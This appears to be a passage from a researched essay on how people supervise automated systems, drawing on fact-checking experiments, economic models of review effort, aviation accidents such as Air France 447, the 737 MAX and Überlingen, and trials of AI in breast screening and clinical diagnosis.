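| The AI when confident; otherwise people, with its assessment | 74.9% |

People improved on the AI when they judged the cases it was unsure about. Showing them the AI's assessment of those cases made almost no difference, because an unsure assessment contains little useful information. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI.

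On the confident cases, participants trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting participants to weigh the AI's assessment properly would have added only 0.1. Professionals may behave differently. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of an earlier study, which found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight, though its results also favoured assigning most cases to either a person or the AI.

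GPT-4o is now an old model. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, people would still do better on about 14 per cent of statements. But their advantage would be so small that the best division of cases between people and the AI would be barely more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. This estimate reuses the human results from 2024 and doesn't count the time people spend. Counting it would favour full automation further.

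Their method needs a trustworthy probability for each case. A true-or-false question can have one, but an AI agent that has spent two days on a report may have made hundreds of choices, and a single confidence figure would be little help in deciding which of them to check. The method also counts every mistake equally. A hospital would want a doctor to see a scan with a 5 per cent chance of cancer, even if the software was right to call it probably normal.

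### How a better machine can weaken the reviewer

Participants in the fact-checking experiment spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided. Some of that saving is sensible, since a confident AI is usually right. But the review rule treats the error rate e and the detection rate d as independent, and if people check less carefully as the machine improves, d falls along with e.

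*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employee who chooses how hard to search for a good option, knowing how often an AI will find one. If the AI has the final say, her search matters only when the AI fails to find a good option, so she has less reason to try as the AI improves. Giving her the final say makes her try harder, but it doesn't fully solve the problem because she can still fall back on the AI's suggestion.

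In a simple version of the model, the employee and her employer want the same thing and the AI has the final say. Without an AI, she would find a good option every time. With an AI that succeeds half the time, she halves her effort and rescues only half of its failures, so the employer gets a good decision 75 per cent of the time. With an AI that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the figure is 91 per cent. Of these three arrangements, the employer does worst with the AI that succeeds half the time. The numbers exaggerate the harm, because no real employee is infallible when working alone and because the employer in this model gains nothing from the effort she saves.

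Athey and colleagues derive four strategies from the model. An employer can replace the employee with a very good AI, or use a weaker one to assist her while she keeps the final say. If her effort responds strongly to the AI's quality, the employer may prefer to make the AI deliberately less reliable so that she stays alert. The employer may also benefit from biasing the AI towards options she dislikes, which gives her a reason to find a better one. An employer would need to be very confident in the model before choosing a worse AI on purpose.

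There is some evidence that people put in less effort when AI helps them. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a description of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters judge 44 job applications. Recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The effect was weaker in the fact-checking experiment. Showing people the AI's assessment reduced their effort by about a tenth, but they were still more accurate than without it.

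A moderate drop in attention can still cancel an improvement in the machine. If the software that sets the dimensions of the metal parts makes errors in 5 per cent of cases and the engineer catches 60 per cent of them, 2 per cent of parts go into production with a software error. If a new version cuts the error rate to 4 per cent but she catches only 30 per cent of the errors, that share rises to 2.8 per cent, and her reviews cost more than they save.

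### Human time as the limit

Even a review that pays for itself takes time, and a faster machine does not shorten it. Suppose goal-setting and checking take a share s of the time a job used to need, and execution, which took the rest, becomes k times faster. The job now takes s + (1 − s)/k of the original time, so the total gain in speed is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. With s = 0.2, making execution ten times faster makes the whole job about 3.6 times faster, and making it a hundred times faster makes the job about 4.8 times faster. The gain can't exceed 5, because the person's fifth of the work remains even if execution takes no time. A person who starts a second job while the machine works on the first can finish more jobs, but each still takes her a fifth of the original time, so her output can't grow more than fivefold either.

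Once execution is fast, reducing human time speeds up the whole job more than making the machine faster. If execution is already ten times faster, doubling its speed raises the overall speedup from 3.6 to 4.2 times, whereas halving the human time raises it to 5.6 times. The formula also assumes that the human part of the work takes no longer than before. But checking unfamiliar work often takes longer than checking one's own, and in software, where agents produce code faster than anyone can read it, code review can become the bottleneck.

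Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply a similar idea to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task. The cost of verifying the result depends on the expert's wage and experience, and on how long mistakes take to show. A programming error may appear in milliseconds, but a bad investment can look fine for years, and whoever approved it carries the risk throughout. Experience makes checking faster, but the most experienced people may charge so much more that their higher fees outweigh the savings from faster work.

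A firm will pay for verification only up to roughly the expected benefit in the review rule minus the damage from wrong corrections. Some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and Catalini and colleagues expect such tasks to become more common because machines improve faster than people can add working hours or gain experience. They predict that firms will check samples instead of every output. They also warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence if both systems make the same mistakes.

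The paper is a theoretical model and does not measure how fast the gap is growing. Its conclusion also depends partly on how it classifies work. Once a check becomes a measurable procedure, such as an automated software test, it counts as execution in the model, so the human verification that remains is difficult by definition. In practice, engineers keep turning difficult checks into routine ones. The paper acknowledges that some machine work has always taken little effort to check. A mathematician, for example, can confirm a proof without knowing how anyone found it.

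Their argument about incentives does not depend on that classification. A firm cares about the part of a loss that it has to pay itself. Suppose the manufacturer's customers bear 80 per cent of the loss whenever a metal part has a wrong dimension, whether the software or the engineer made the error. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the manufacturer's expected benefit from a review falls from $300 to $60. Its expected cost falls only from $145 to $69, because it still pays the full $50 for the engineer's time. It will skip the review, even though the review would save the manufacturer and its customers $155 between them.

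## Monitoring and taking over on the flight deck

The law requires airliners to have two pilots, partly so that one can check the other. An airline therefore can't drop the second pilot to save money, whereas a manufacturer can drop a review that costs more than it saves. Decades of accident investigations, many of them precise to the second, record how this supervision worked or failed.

### Two pilots and an autopilot

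For most of a flight, the autopilot holds the altitude and heading that the crew has selected, and a linked system, autothrust, controls the engines. The pilots divide the remaining work between two roles. The pilot flying is in charge of the aircraft's path and chooses the autopilot's modes and targets, even if he doesn't touch the controls for hours. The pilot monitoring (formerly "pilot not flying") usually handles the radio, reads the checklists, and watches the aircraft and the other pilot. The roles don't depend on rank, so a captain often monitors while a copilot flies.

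Much of the cross-checking is routine. When a controller clears the aircraft to a new altitude, the pilot monitoring repeats the number over the radio, the pilot flying dials it in, and both confirm what the display shows. They also call out autopilot mode changes, which the Air Inter crew near Strasbourg failed to do. The two pilots read the same instruments and have agreed on the same plan, so they often miss the same things. Two pilots who each missed one error in ten would both miss only one in a hundred if their misses were independent, but the overlap makes the rate higher.

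Experiments show that people often miss automation failures when they have other tasks to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to steer a cursor and manage fuel by hand while an automated system looked after simulated engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. When they had nothing to do except monitor, they caught nearly all. The volunteers weren't airline pilots. The automation also failed far more often than an autopilot does, so real failures are probably harder to notice, although pilots have alarms and a colleague to help them.

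Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of twenty experienced pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots looked at the basic flight instruments much more than at the display of autopilot modes. They often failed to verify a mode they had selected or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at the mode display without working out what it meant for the aircraft.

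Despite these weaknesses, airline flying is very safe. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million. There was only one in 2023, so a single year's count is weak evidence of a trend. Barnett and Reyes (2024) estimated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

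Cockpit automation spread during those decades, but so did more reliable engines, ground proximity warnings, better weather forecasts and training in how crews work together. Nobody can isolate the autopilot's effect by comparing accident rates. The most automated aircraft are also the newest, which makes them safer for other reasons. Accident records also leave out the failures that pilots corrected in time. A working group advising the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) concluded in 2013 that pilots frequently reduce risks in this way and that the aviation system relies on it.

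### Air France flight 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Shortly after 02:00 Universal Time, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. The man in the right seat, who was flying, was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The copilot in the left seat had 6,547. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, uses data from the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next.

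The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched from "normal law", in which computers prevent a stall, to "alternate law", in which they don't. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

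| Time | What happened | What failed in the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnected. The right-seat copilot said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up. | Handling: his inputs destabilised an aircraft that had been in level flight. |
| 2:10:16 | The left-seat copilot said they had lost the speeds, then read out fault messages in a disorganised way. | Diagnosis: neither man connected the lost speeds with the procedure for that fault. |
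| 2:10:25–2:10:50 | The left-seat copilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The nose came down, but the aircraft kept climbing. | Cross-checking: he noticed late, and his colleague didn't correct the climb enough. |
| 2:10:51 | A continuous stall warning began. The right-seat copilot set maximum thrust and kept pulling the nose up. | Response to the warning: neither man identified the approaching stall. |
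| 2:11:37 | The left-seat copilot took control. His colleague took it back almost at once without saying so. | Transfer of control: they had no clear agreement on who was flying. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returned. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. | Renewed diagnosis: three pilots still didn't recognise the stall. |
| About 2:13:47 | Both copilots moved their controls at once, and the right-seat copilot told the other to go ahead. | Transfer of control: this came too late to help. |
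| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board. | |

A pilot formally took over as soon as the autopilot disconnected, by claiming the controls. He then had to fly by hand at high altitude, which airline pilots rarely practise. The procedure for unreliable airspeed is mostly to hold a known nose angle and thrust setting until the readings return. The left-hand speed reading was wrong for only 29 seconds. At 2:10:49, the wings were under control and met the air at an angle of less than five degrees, so the aircraft had not yet stalled. Two seconds later the continuous stall warning began, and the copilot responded by raising the nose again.

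The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speeds had fallen so low that the computers treated them as invalid. When the copilot finally lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot who didn't already know he was in a stall could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was the mistake.

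The second pilot caught part of the problem when he saw the climb and asked for a descent, but he couldn't feel his colleague's inputs because the two sidesticks on an A330 aren't mechanically linked. He was also trying to read fault messages and call the captain. The captain had nearly 11,000 flying hours, but he came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had missed how the situation developed. Bainbridge's point that a person taking over needs time to understand the state of the process applies more to the captain than to either copilot.

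All three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but according to the BEA the copilots had not practised the procedure or manual handling at high altitude. Other Airbus crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and kept control, so the fault was survivable, but the crew had to recognise it while alarms sounded and messages appeared. The BEA made 41 recommendations, on subjects including pilot training, cockpit design and the arrangements for relieving a captain. The BEA doesn't apportion blame, but a French court ruled on that question in 2026.

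### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the Air France pilots, who knew they had lost the autopilot, pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had to counter a system that most of them didn't know existed. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. The original version relied on one sensor at a time and could activate again after the pilot had corrected it.

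Boeing's safety assessment assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the crew would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and correct it within a few seconds. Pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which ends with flipping two switches that cut power to its motor. Boeing reasoned that pilots could use this procedure without knowing about MCAS, and with the FAA's agreement it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

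On 29 October 2018, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The control column shook from take-off onwards to warn of a stall, and the pilots also had unreliable speed and altitude readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than twenty times with the switches on his control column. He then handed control to the copilot, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the sea with 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the stabiliser motor and reached their destination. Lion Air's mechanics did not find the fault before the next flight.

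In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. It found that Boeing had tested an unwanted stabiliser movement in a simulator, but without the sensor failure that could cause it or the other warnings that would follow. The test pilots therefore had only one problem to recognise, while the Lion Air crew faced several at once. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had once taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, compared with the four seconds or so allowed in Boeing's assessment, and had considered the result catastrophic.

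The second accident was the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, which killed 157 people. Boeing and the FAA had already reminded pilots of the stabiliser procedure, and the crew did cut the power to the motor. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the backup wheel by hand against the force of the air. They seem to have restored the power to move the stabiliser electrically, and MCAS activated again. American and French investigators objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's handling, including the high thrust setting. Knowing about the system helps, but a pilot also needs enough time and a correction that still works in the conditions the fault has created.

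Boeing's redesign made the pilots' task easier. MCAS now compares two sensors and activates only once for each event, and a pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Regulators also required simulator training before the aircraft could return to service. It began returning in late 2020.

### The Überlingen collision

Giving the pilot the final say sometimes makes a flight more dangerous. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, near the town of Überlingen. The Swiss controller handling them was working at two screens while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual alert that should have warned him of a conflict. He noticed the danger late, and when he told the Tupolev to descend, the aircraft were 43 seconds from colliding.

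Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby traffic and gives pilots instructions for avoiding a collision. The two units exchange signals so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. Seven seconds after the controller began his instruction, the Tupolev's unit commanded a climb and the Boeing's a descent. The Boeing's crew followed the command. On the Tupolev, a pilot pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction to descend and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided and all 71 people on board died.

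German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japan Airlines jets in January 2001.

In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS avoidance command immediately, even if it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such a manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

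The case for obeying TCAS over a controller applies only to avoiding a collision, where TCAS measures the other aircraft directly and coordinates both manoeuvres. A controller can't see a TCAS command on an ordinary radar screen and may not hear about it in time. If both crews follow TCAS, their aircraft separate, but if one follows TCAS and the other follows the controller, they may fly towards each other. Leaving each crew to use its own judgement therefore makes both less safe. The case would be much weaker for a system like the original MCAS, which could act on a single faulty sensor.

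### Flying with one pilot at the controls

Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 for approval of "extended minimum-crew operations" on large aircraft, according to Travel Tomorrow. Both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing, but one could leave to rest during the cruise. Airbus argued that new technology would let crews organise their time in the cockpit better. EASA accepted in its terms of reference that automation had made aircraft more resilient and given pilots better support, but required any new arrangement to be at least as safe as the current one.

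EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to examine whether this was possible. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) first described how two pilots handle a flight today, then went through the same scenarios with one pilot alone, from routine radio calls to fires, engine failures and loss of cabin pressure. For each scenario, they considered what the second pilot normally contributes and whether a system or procedure could replace it. Their evidence came from earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators.

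European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. The new rest periods would last 120 to 150 minutes, and the researchers looked at several hazards that the longer rests would create or worsen.

In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. Cameras, eye trackers and other sensors could not yet detect incapacitation as well as a person in the next seat, especially when the pilot was confused rather than unconscious. A system that detects problems from unusual control inputs would also be slow when the pilot has little to do during cruise. Some small aircraft can land themselves in an emergency, but a system still has to detect that the pilot needs help.

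*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a companion study of flights with only one pilot on board, cites US accident data from 1980 to 1989. The data include 32 cases of pilot incapacitation on charter and similar flights, with 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. On scheduled airline flights there were 51 cases, and in each the other pilot recovered the aircraft. Accident records may omit charter flights that ended safely, so these figures aren't reliable survival rates. In the pilot survey, crew members noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. That figure is uncertain too, because the survey didn't define the term and many respondents probably included fatigue.

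In the A320 experiment, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Rutten and colleagues considered having cabin crew enter the cockpit about every fifteen minutes, which would also relieve boredom. But a pilot could fall asleep just after a visit, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

**Sleep inertia.** People think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. The other pilot would need the sleeping pilot most urgently when something had gone wrong, and would not want to wait that long. Pilots in the experiments had difficulty keeping to a fixed recovery time, and some called it unrealistic if the captain was resting. The crews handled an engine fire about as well after an interrupted rest as without one. This is mildly encouraging, but few crews took part, and the resting pilot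 was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot might have only 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask.

In the A350 experiment, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew corrected this only after the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software can check some predictable actions, such as whether the crew has entered a valid altitude, but the researchers found no replacement for a colleague who questions a decision, so a pilot working alone would have to check his own decisions.

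Even using the toilet is a problem, because the pilot at the controls could not leave his seat during the planned rest period. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet visits on average, which is about as long as that period.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that one pilot in cruise is as safe as two. This is a weaker claim than a measured drop in safety, which the study did not try to establish. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so the study could not assess how well those systems would work. Its conclusion is still reasonable, because manufacturers asking to remove a safeguard should have to show that they can replace it.

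The benefits are uncertain as well. Manufacturers hope to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, but the researchers expect no economic gain unless regulators let crews work longer shifts. They also couldn't say whether the extra opportunities to rest would leave pilots less tired.

Some small business jets already fly with one pilot, under conditions that include a working autopilot. Regulators accept this partly because fewer people would die in a crash. The conditions can be hard to enforce. On 28 September 2026, the FAA announced that it would stop granting exemptions for one pilot to fly certain Cessna Citation jets designed for two, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft*. The agency had found incomplete training records and falsified pilot checks. With one pilot, these jets had accidents at about twice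 the rate of other Citations flown by one pilot. The comparison doesn't show how much safer a second pilot would have made them.

EASA now wants to develop "smart cockpit" technology, including systems that monitor a pilot's alertness, and first prove its value on flights with two pilots. On those flights, airlines could compare what a sensor detects with what the other pilot notices, but it would be harder to learn how a pilot behaves after two hours alone.

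Manufacturers had hoped that by 2027 or 2028 they could begin flights with one pilot at the controls during cruise. In January 2025, EASA postponed its decision on the rules from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). The 2030 date no longer stands, and EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the rulemaking task as on hold at the end of October 2025, under a new title that mentions smart cockpits instead of smaller crews. EASA is continuing separate work on rules for AI in aviation. In September 2026, it was moving towards specific requirements for each field, as developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

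## Checking machine judgements in medicine

European breast screening also relies on two people checking each other. Guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, because the second reader finds some cancers that the first misses. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found only about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists. Aviation regulators had no good evidence on whether technology could replace the second pilot, but there is evidence from a large randomised trial on whether it could replace the second radiologist.

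### The MASAI trial

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, as usual. In the other group, software called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations received each score.

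One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists always knew the score. For scores of 8 and above, the software marked suspicious areas, but the radiologist read the images first without the marks and then with them. For the 1 per cent of examinations with the highest risk, radiologists had instructions to call the woman back for tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

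A radiologist therefore still read every scan, but most scans no longer had a second reading. If nine-tenths of examinations need one reading and a tenth need two, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, or 45 per cent fewer. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings with AI support and 83,231 without it, a reduction of 44.3 per cent. The reduction in hours may be smaller, because a scan with AI marks may take longer to read.

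The researchers' main measure was interval cancer, meaning breast cancer that screening did not detect and that is diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the same women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, also reports those rates.

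| Measure | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would pass if it led to at most 20 per cent more interval cancers than double reading. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so AI support only just passed. This result shows non-inferiority but does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, citing 82 with AI support against 93 with double reading, but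 a difference of 11 among more than 100,000 women could easily be due to chance. Under the trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), the researchers could claim superiority only if the reduction was both statistically and clinically significant.

The statistically significant rise in sensitivity came mostly from about 80 extra cancers found at screening, so it has less to do with missed cancers than it seems to. The interval cancer and sensitivity figures together imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI support and 260 without. Some of the extra cancers would have caused symptoms after the two-year follow-up, and finding them early may have spared the women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused harm. In the analysis of the first 80,000 women, 60 of the cancers found with AI support had not spread into surrounding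 tissue, compared with 38 with double reading. As Sánchez points out, none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of harmless cancers.

The radiologist who reads alone also has a monotonous job. In earlier studies of the same software, 87 to 90 per cent of screen-detected cancers were in the group scoring 10. If that held in MASAI, fewer than one in a thousand of the remaining examinations contained a cancer that a radiologist would normally detect. Bainbridge would have doubted that anyone could stay alert when cancers were so rare. The final results rule out a large rise in missed cancers, but they don't show how much the lone reader contributed, because no group in the trial had these examinations read by software alone.

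All the reading took place at one hospital unit in Malmö, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to use AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

The software used in MASAI was usually right. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues tested what radiologists do when the machine is wrong. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. To establish trust, they made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

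| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience protected radiologists somewhat, but even the most experienced group read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes another simulation, in which 20 trainees in breast imaging also showed less automation bias at the higher level of training (odds ratio 0.09). Those trainees read descriptions of images rather than the images themselves.

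The gap between the two columns combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm from wrong advice, because nobody in the Dratsch experiment read without suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline, and wrong advice reduced accuracy below it. A wrong BI-RADS category doesn't always mean a missed cancer, and the radiologists in the Dratsch experiment knew that no patient depended on their answers.

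The bigger limitation is that 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept. The figures in the table give inexperienced readers an average accuracy of about 62 per cent across the 40 mammograms. If only 3 per cent of suggestions were wrong and the same readers reacted the same way, their average would be about 78 per cent. They might react worse, though, if rare errors made them less watchful. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists can follow wrong advice on images they are able to judge for themselves, but it can't show how often this happens in a clinic.

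Dratsch and colleagues studied wrong suggestions, but in screening the greater danger is a cancer that the software fails to mark. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI marks while researchers tracked their eye movements. The readers' median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. In MASAI, radiologists had to look at the images before seeing any marks, which may give some protection, although they already knew the risk score.

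Doctors also follow bad advice from each other. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or from a human expert. In a programme with two human readers, the second may be just as inclined to agree with a mistaken colleague, particularly if she can see his assessment before making her own, as in the Swedish programme.

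### Combining a prediction with other evidence

In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, radiologists relied too little on an AI's predictions, whereas those in the Dratsch experiment relied too much on the machine. The researchers separately varied whether radiologists saw the predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. The history improved the radiologists' assessments. The predictions improved accuracy in some cases and reduced it in others, and average accuracy did not rise.

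Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, and the AI gives a warning that is six times as common. If the shadow and the warning are independent evidence, she should multiply the odds by both numbers, which gives 24 to 9, or a probability of about 73 per cent. But the AI may have reacted to the same shadow. If her observation adds nothing to the AI's warning, she should multiply only by six, which gives 6 to 9, or 40 per cent.

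The radiologists in the experiment gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent although both rested on the same image. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more might correct the weighting, but they would still count the same evidence twice.

The results may differ from those of the Dratsch experiment partly because the radiologists saw a different form of advice. The Dratsch experiment gave them a suggested category, which a reader can simply adopt, whereas a reader given a probability has to combine it with her own view. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the two experiments directly, and they also differed in the images and the quality of the advice.

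### Physicians using language models

A language model can suggest a diagnosis from a written description of a patient, usually with an explanation. The best-known early trial, by Goh and colleagues in 2024, is now mostly of historical interest because it used GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 26 fully trained physicians and 24 residents had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group could use GPT-4 as well as the usual reference sources, and the other had only the reference sources. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians had written poor prompts or dismissed advice that contradicted their first impression, but they had not measured either.

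Several newer trials found clear benefits. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases. It also summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues of two ways for doctors and AI to work together, and one by Qazi and colleagues of physicians in a poorer country who had taken a course on using AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. In some of these, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses.

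| Trial | Without the AI | With the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (2026) | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Qazi and colleagues (2026) | 42.6% | 71.4% | – |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 62.3% | 74.6% | – |

The rows aren't comparable because the cases and scoring differed. In the last two trials, doctors could list up to three diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if one of them was right. The doctors without AI in those trials had no other reference sources either, whereas those in Goh's trial did, so part of the benefit may come from having any help at all.

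The kidney trial shows most clearly that the AI's advantage was lost when participants rejected its correct suggestions. Bentegeac and colleagues recruited 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, who completed 556 case evaluations. Those in the AI group answered, saw GPT-5's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In 178 evaluations, the participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5 suggested the right one, but participants corrected only 85 of these answers. Cases written for a trial usually contain everything needed to find the diagnosis, so missing information probably wasn't why doctors rejected correct suggestions.

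Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only one of 69 correct answers became wrong after a participant saw a wrong suggestion. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because probably few of the 69 came with a wrong suggestion. They appear to be all the answers that were correct at first, and GPT-5 was right in about three-quarters of cases overall. Before seeing the suggestion, the AI group got only 25.4 per cent of answers right, compared with 37.2 per cent in the group without AI. The difference may be due to chance, or the AI group may have put less effort into a first answer that they knew they could change.

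Cusacovich and colleagues had a better way to measure the effect of wrong suggestions. In consultations without AI support, their assistant still produced suggestions, but the doctors couldn't see them. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis 38.8 per cent of the time if it was hidden and 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see it. The study was small, and the difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant. But the study suggests that counting how often doctors agree with a wrong AI exaggerates automation bias, because the same cases mislead both doctors and AI. Consultations with the assistant took about 11 per cent longer. One author is affiliated with the company that makes it.

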